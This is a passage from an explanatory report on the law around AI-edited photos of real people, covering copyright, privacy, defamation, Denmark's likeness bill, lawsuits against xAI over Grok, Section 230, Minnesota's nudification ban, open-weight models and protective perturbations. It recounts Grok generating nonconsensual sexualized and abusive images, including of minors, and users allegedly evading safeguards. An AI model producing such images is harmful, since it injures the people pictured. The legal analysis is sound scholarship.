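Removing a headscarf falls outside both definitions, since hair isn't intimate under either law. Both edits that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges, the lingerie and the removed hijab, could therefore fall outside the Take It Down Act. France's criminal code has a more suitable law, which bans publishing a montage made with someone's image without consent, unless the picture is obviously a montage or the publisher says it is. The ban isn't limited to sexual content or to AI, so it could apply to a picture like the one Julien Odoul posted. But a caption admitting the change could make the picture legal.

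A fake image of someone being arrested isn't intimate either, so the victim would have to rely on other laws. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would require American platforms to remove AI-generated images of people who hadn't licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill could help victims of edits involving bikinis, headscarves or arrests, but it would also affect far more political speech than the Take It Down Act does.

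### Why the person in the photo often can't use copyright

Copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, because it protects creative choices such as framing and lighting, not the subject's face. Many people assume instead that they own the photos they appear in. If a friend took the picture of the coworker in her summer dress, the friend probably owns the copyright. An employer often owns a staff photographer's photos, and a contract can transfer the rights to somebody else.

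Copyright works well for an altered selfie. An edit that keeps a recognizable part of the original may infringe the owner's right to control adaptations, whether or not the result is intimate. Section 230 doesn't protect American websites from copyright claims, so most have a procedure for removing infringing pictures. If a friend took the photo, the friend could use this procedure on behalf of the person pictured or transfer the copyright to that person in writing.

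The procedure has drawbacks. A website may pass the complaint, including the victim's contact details, to the person who posted the edit, which could be dangerous if he is stalking her. If he objects, she may have to sue to keep the picture offline, and for most American photos she must register the copyright first. If he took the original photo, perhaps while they were a couple, he owns the copyright.

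### Privacy, reputation and publicity

Several other kinds of claim depend on the person in the picture instead of the photographer.

European data protection law treats a recognizable photo as personal data, and people can ask whoever controls the data to erase it. An edit that removes a woman's headscarf could also involve information about her religion, which gets extra protection. The law doesn't cover purely personal activities. These may include making an edit at home and showing it to nobody, but they generally don't include posting it publicly. The law also has exceptions for journalism and artistic expression.

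Defamation law protects people's reputations against false factual claims, so it suits a realistic picture of someone in handcuffs who was never arrested. American public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth, but someone who faked the picture would have trouble denying that they knew. The picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong is a harder case because she really was arrested. Only her tears were false, and crying isn't shameful. The American government is also immune to libel suits, which would protect it if she sued over the White House's post.

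Defamation is also a poor fit for the Grok pictures, since viewers knew they were fake. Many American states also recognize a claim called *false light*, for misleading portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. This claim could cover the tears, but it may not cover an obvious fake because it also requires a false impression.

A right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their likeness. If a swimwear company had put the bikini picture of Yukari in an advertisement, she might have a strong claim in many states. A stranger who posts it to mock her isn't selling anything, so this right often won't help her.

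### Denmark's proposed right to one's likeness

Denmark wants to close many of these gaps with a general right. On October 8, 2026, its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent and require platforms to remove them quickly. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent. The right isn't in force yet, but Stampe hoped the law would take effect at the turn of the year.

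Such a right wouldn't depend on nudity or damage to someone's reputation, so it could cover the bikini picture and the false arrest scene. Whether it would cover the headscarf picture is less certain, because most of it would still be a real photo, and a court might have to decide whether it counts as a digital imitation. The proposal targets sharing, so the man in the example could still make his picture and keep it.

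The government put these rights in copyright law, an approach that *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026) describes as novel. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called it the wrong legal framework. A question to the minister in the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025) built on this criticism, noting that copyright traditionally encourages people to share creative work through licenses and payment, while the new right is meant to stop sharing. This difference matters if people can sell the right, because a model who signed away control of her likeness for one campaign might later have trouble objecting to an edit.

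Satire is the hardest case for a right this broad. A realistic picture of a minister asleep on a pile of cash uses the minister's likeness without consent, and the joke may depend on doing so. The Danish bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Folketinget records that Justitia, a Danish think tank, had objected to similar wording in the 2025 draft because Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation". A platform unsure whether the picture of the minister was satire or misinformation might remove it to be safe.

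## The responsibility of companies that build editing tools

Denmark's bill would apply to people who share fake pictures and to platforms that host them. Mostly because of Grok, courts in the United States and Britain are now considering whether the company that built the editing tool also owes something to the person in the photo.

The case for such a duty is a short argument:

1. Whoever can prevent a harm most reliably and cheaply should have a duty to prevent it.
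2. People can't reliably protect photos of themselves.
3. Companies that run hosted editors can block many harmful requests.
4. These companies therefore have a duty to block them.

### Who should have to prevent the harm

The idea of giving the duty to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply comes from the economic study of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". The American judge Learned Hand had already used a similar rule in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under this rule, someone who skips a precaution is careless if:

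B < P · L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

Taken literally, the principle could give the duty to the wrong person, because the easiest way to keep strangers from editing a photo is not to post it. According to Bot Mutiny, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh says that about nine days after she reported Grok's pictures of her to police, they advised her to make her X account private. For the founder of a public website, that means giving up much of her audience, so the advice seems easy to follow only if that loss is ignored.

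The principle also does not account for who created the risk. X put an editor under other people's photos and later limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. A better version would require a company that creates a risk for its own benefit to take any precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it prevents. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) made a similar argument to regulators in January, blaming "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company" rather than a chatbot acting on its own.

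There is good evidence that people can't protect their own photos. Most perturbations barely affect commercial editors. MIRAGE has more effect, but it adds visible noise and relies on a filter that the editor's company can change at any time. Some of the people suing xAI could not have protected their photos, because the editor didn't exist when the photos were taken. A Wyoming woman, for example, alleges that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from her childhood photo (Mullick, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*, 2026).

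Companies can block some requests, since three of Grok's competitors refused every request in Reuters' January test. Some precautions don't require a filter. Attorneys general from Washington, D.C., and more than two dozen states and territories asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok can edit what they post, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*. X already knows who posted each photo, so adding this control would probably take little work.

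### When blocking costs too much

Filters also refuse lawful edits, and this is part of the burden B. Suppose a share p of all requests is abusive, and a filter catches a share c of those and wrongly refuses a share w of the harmless ones. If one abusive edit does harm H and one wrongful refusal does harm R, the filter does more good than harm when:

p · c · H > (1 − p) · w · R

For the hypothetical filter described earlier, where one request in 1,000 is abusive, H has to be more than 21 times R. A fake nude of a real person in public easily meets this condition, because a customer who can't try on a swimsuit digitally loses very little.

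If only one request in 100,000 is abusive, H has to be about 2,100 times R. Requests to remove a hat or headscarf might be abusive this rarely, since most people who make them probably want to change a picture of themselves or a friend. A company could reasonably allow such edits in general but refuse them when a user wants to alter a photo that another user posted. Its duty therefore depends on the kind of edit and what it knows about the request.

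### The reply that users are to blame

X's safety team responded to the lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon by saying that users deliberately got around its safeguards. It added that the company had tightened its protections and works with law enforcement (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). xAI has also sued users it accuses of evading its blocks.

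A man who asks a hosted editor for a nude picture of his coworker is the main wrongdoer, but this doesn't excuse the company that operates the editor. The company receives the photo and the request, makes the picture on its own computers, and could refuse every time. Its role is closer to that of a photo lab whose staff doctor pictures for anyone who asks than to that of a knife maker, who isn't present when a customer stabs someone.

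The strangers who replied to Julie Yukari's post typed plain requests, and Reuters' reporters told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented. Neither group had a safeguard to get around. The company's explanation that users evade its safeguards is more plausible for pictures made after xAI added its restrictions, and no company can be expected to stop every determined user.

xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, which led to at least 244 arrests. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) gives these figures, which concern images of child exploitation. They suggest that the company can recognize many illegal images, but not how many it prevented. American law also requires companies to report apparent child abuse material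 that they know about.

### Virginia, Oregon and consumer protection law

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to have xAI in their names. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February. Both states rely on existing consumer protection laws, and neither court has ruled on the allegations.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about safeguards | Alleged | Alleged |
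| Hiding known risks or defects | Alleged | Alleged |
| Offering Grok without adequate safeguards | Not a separate claim | Alleged to be unlawful in itself |
| Maximum penalty per willful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | Court order, restitution, return of gains | Court order, return of gains |

In a complaint quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".

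Under consumer protection law, the states can build a case on what the companies told the public, without proving who asked for each picture. But a claim about misleading statements might succeed without establishing any duty to the people pictured, and a company could avoid such a claim in future by promising less. Oregon's argument that inadequate safeguards are unlawful in themselves is closer to the duty described above.

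The penalties depend on how the courts count violations. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants its court to count every misleading statement, omission and unfair tactic separately. A thousand willful violations could cost up to $25 million in Oregon and $2.5 million in Virginia. A court order might matter more than the penalties to people in photos, because it could require changes to the editing tool.

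Baltimore had sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance. In its complaint, the City of Baltimore (2026) asks for civil penalties, restitution and an order to stop the alleged practices.

### Suits by the people pictured

Several people have sued, arguing that Grok is a defective product. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost, a test close to Learned Hand's rule. Competing tools refuse requests that Grok fulfilled, which is evidence that a safer design was possible.

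Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, filed one of the first of these suits on January 15, 2026. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, a law review article on deepfakes and AI liability, begins with her case. Plaintiffs like her face obstacles because courts disagree about whether software is a product, and product liability law developed mainly around physical injuries, not humiliation.

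A *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed eight days later also treats Grok as a product, and describes Grok itself, not just its users, as undressing women. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that another proposed class action, from August, alleges that xAI uses such pictures to train Grok further. If so, the company benefits directly from the abuse, which would strengthen the case for a duty.

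In a suit filed in federal court in California on November 18, Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that Grok produced images that put her in lingerie, removed her hijab, and added a racial slur to her forehead. She argues in her complaint that removing her hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity", Bot Mutiny reports. If a court accepts this as a harm in its own right, a filter that detects only nudity may not be enough.

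Much of the legal dispute so far has been about where people can sue. X's terms of service require lawsuits to be filed in northern Texas, and xAI argues that this applies to people in the photos who have X accounts. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the dispute in a proposed class action with four plaintiffs. The company says that the three who use X clicked "Got it" on notices about new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI hasn't produced a screenshot of either of its sign-up screens or specified which plaintiff saw which, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later changes. The fourth plaintiff, who isn't alleged to have an account, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor.

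In September, the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In a separate case, St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms shouldn't apply because she is suing over pictures made without her consent, not over her own use of X. But in July a federal judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Neither judge ruled on whether xAI is liable.

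### Does Section 230 cover a company's own images?

Section 230 protects a website from many lawsuits over information "provided by another information content provider". The law counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. If a user makes a fake nude with another company's app and posts it on X, the user is the provider and X is generally protected. If Grok makes the picture, the user supplies the photo and the request, but the company's model generates the naked body.

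xAI could argue that the user chose the illegal result and that Grok is a neutral tool, like a word processor someone uses to write a libelous letter. Courts in California and other western states ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A word processor adds nothing to the libel, while an image editor generates the very part of the picture that does the harm. This makes the comparison weak for nudification.

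The closest ruling may be *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Investors who had lost money in a stock scam alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated images and text for the fraudulent ads. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had helped create the ads. On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which other scam victims complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted such ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't protect anything new that a model adds to the user's material.

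This reading would help people whose photos Grok altered, but it comes from a single trial judge who had to assume that the allegations were true. The judge also dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law blocked the investors' claims. That law doesn't block suits over altered photos, but the people suing must still prove a defect or another violation after getting past Section 230.

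Three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned their photos into child sexual abuse material, and their suit could let a court rule directly on how Section 230 applies to such images (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230*). A company that loses its Section 230 argument early may have to defend the case for years. In August, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that denied it Section 230 immunity, in an opinion by Judge Nguyen (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026).

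Section 230 can also be an obstacle to claims about false safety promises. In September, a judge dismissed a suit alleging that Google advertised its app store as safe while it carried scam apps, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Virginia and Oregon can point to an important difference, since outsiders made the scam apps but the defendants' own model, Grok, made the pictures.

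### Privacy law and the regulators

Privacy law offers a more direct route, because it protects people in photos whether or not they use the service. In Europe, the exemption for purely personal activities might cover a man who nudifies a woman's photo at home, but it doesn't cover the company that processes the photo for him. The company would need a legal basis for using the woman's personal data, and it could not plausibly claim that she consented.

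Jess Asato's British claim against xAI relies partly on data protection law. Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI in February 2026, and Canada's privacy commissioner investigated whether the two companies had valid consent to use people's personal information to create deepfakes.

Other regulators opened investigations in January 2026 into how X managed the risk. Ofcom is examining whether X met its duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The European Commission is examining, under the Digital Services Act, whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Under these laws, regulators judge a company by what it did before launch and how it reacted afterward, and don't require it to block every harmful edit. This approach suits operators because their filters can never be perfect.

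California's attorney general gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop illegal images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). The letter cited laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair competition.

### Bans on nudification tools

Minnesota passed the first US state ban on AI nudification. The law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part not visible in the original. The ban applies as soon as the tool makes the image, even if nobody shares it. Victims can sue, and only one legislator in the state House didn't support the ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

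xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the right to free speech. The company said the ban could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire, such as an image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The US Justice Department backed xAI's challenge, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticizes both Musk's company and the law, which it considers too broad.

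On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before going to court, and Frank found that it hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. He wrote of the "undisputed harm" from nudification technology but called the constitutional issues complex (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on those issues.

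Frank's ruling lasted less than a month. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges objected to the idea of a ban or only to the way Minnesota wrote it.

The penalties are a good reason to worry that companies will withhold lawful edits too. Minnesota can fine a company $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. Suppose an editor handles a million requests and its filter lets through one forbidden picture per 10,000 requests. If users download each of those 100 pictures once, the company could owe $50 million. xAI told the court that it would suspend features in Minnesota to avoid this risk, which would have taken harmless edits away from everyone there.

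An exception for companies that take effective precautions would reduce this problem. The European Parliament included one when it proposed the EU's ban on nudification tools in March 2026. The ban has applied since the first week of December, so there is little experience with it yet. With such an exception, a regulator has to judge how well a filter works. This takes more work than counting pictures, but it gives the company a reason to improve the filter instead of shutting down the editor.

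Britain chose a narrower target. In December 2025, its government announced that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools, and the following month it described this as a ban on apps with no other purpose. Such a ban would restrict almost no lawful editing, but it would also exclude general editors such as Grok, which made far more sexualized pictures in nine days than most nudification apps could.

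### Makers of open-weight models

A company can't block requests to an open-weight model after releasing it, so the argument for a duty to refuse doesn't apply. But before release, the company can remove sexual pictures from the training data, test how readily the model undresses people in photos, and decide not to publish a version that does so easily.

These precautions also have drawbacks. In 2022, Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company relaxed it for version 2.1 a few weeks later. Others can also train a missing ability back into a model, so a careful release may only delay abuse.

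It would be unfair to hold the original maker liable for every picture made with a copy of its model, especially if someone else retrained the copy to remove clothes. That person is much more clearly responsible, because nudification was their purpose. The original maker could reasonably be required to test for foreseeable abuse before release and fix what it can at low cost. A stricter rule could eliminate the benefits of open-weight models, including benefits to people in photos, since researchers need a model's parameters to calculate precise perturbations.

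Websites that distribute these models have more control than the makers do. They can take down a version advertised for undressing people. When visitors run a model on the website's computers, the site can check each request, so it should have the same duty as any other operator of a hosted editor.

### App stores and payment firms

Apple and Google can't see what people do inside an editing app, but they review apps before selling them and often take a share of the revenue. An app that advertises undressing people is easy to recognize, and removing it blocks hardly any lawful edits. The case for removing a general app such as Grok is weaker, because millions of people use it for other things. A store could instead require the developer to show that the app refuses nudification requests, and test this with photos of volunteers.

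Payment firms know even less about individual pictures, but they can cut off a nudification service's income. This is effective against businesses whose owners hide abroad, beyond the reach of courts. California law presumes that a firm is knowingly helping a deepfake pornography business if the firm keeps providing it with essential services for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of illegal activity. This rule is sensible because it doesn't require the firm to search for abuse itself.

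A broader duty could lead payment firms to drop lawful adult businesses or art sites to be safe, and a site that loses all its payment providers often can't continue. Requiring a specific complaint with evidence, and giving the business a chance to answer it, would reduce this danger.

### Researchers who publish protection tools

Researchers who develop protective perturbations don't create harmful edits, but they can give people false confidence in a tool, and those people suffer if it fails. Virginia and Oregon make a similar complaint about Grok, arguing that the companies' assurances shaped what people expected when they posted photos on X. Consumer protection law may not apply to a free academic tool, but exaggerated promises about one can also persuade people to post their photos.

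Developers can test a perturbation against ten editors and several kinds of purification, which users can't do, and they often already have the results. Stating the limits takes them almost no extra effort, so the argument that they have a duty to do so is very strong.

Anyone publishing a protection tool's weaknesses should disclose that the protection can be removed, but leave out working instructions, which could help abusers. An abuser can find out that removal is possible by trying it, while the owner of the photo usually can't.

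Most users will see only the download page, so developers should put their warnings there and not just in the last section of a paper. They should list the editors they tested, the date of the tests, and how often the protection failed after compression and purification. They should also tell people not to post a photo they would otherwise have kept private.
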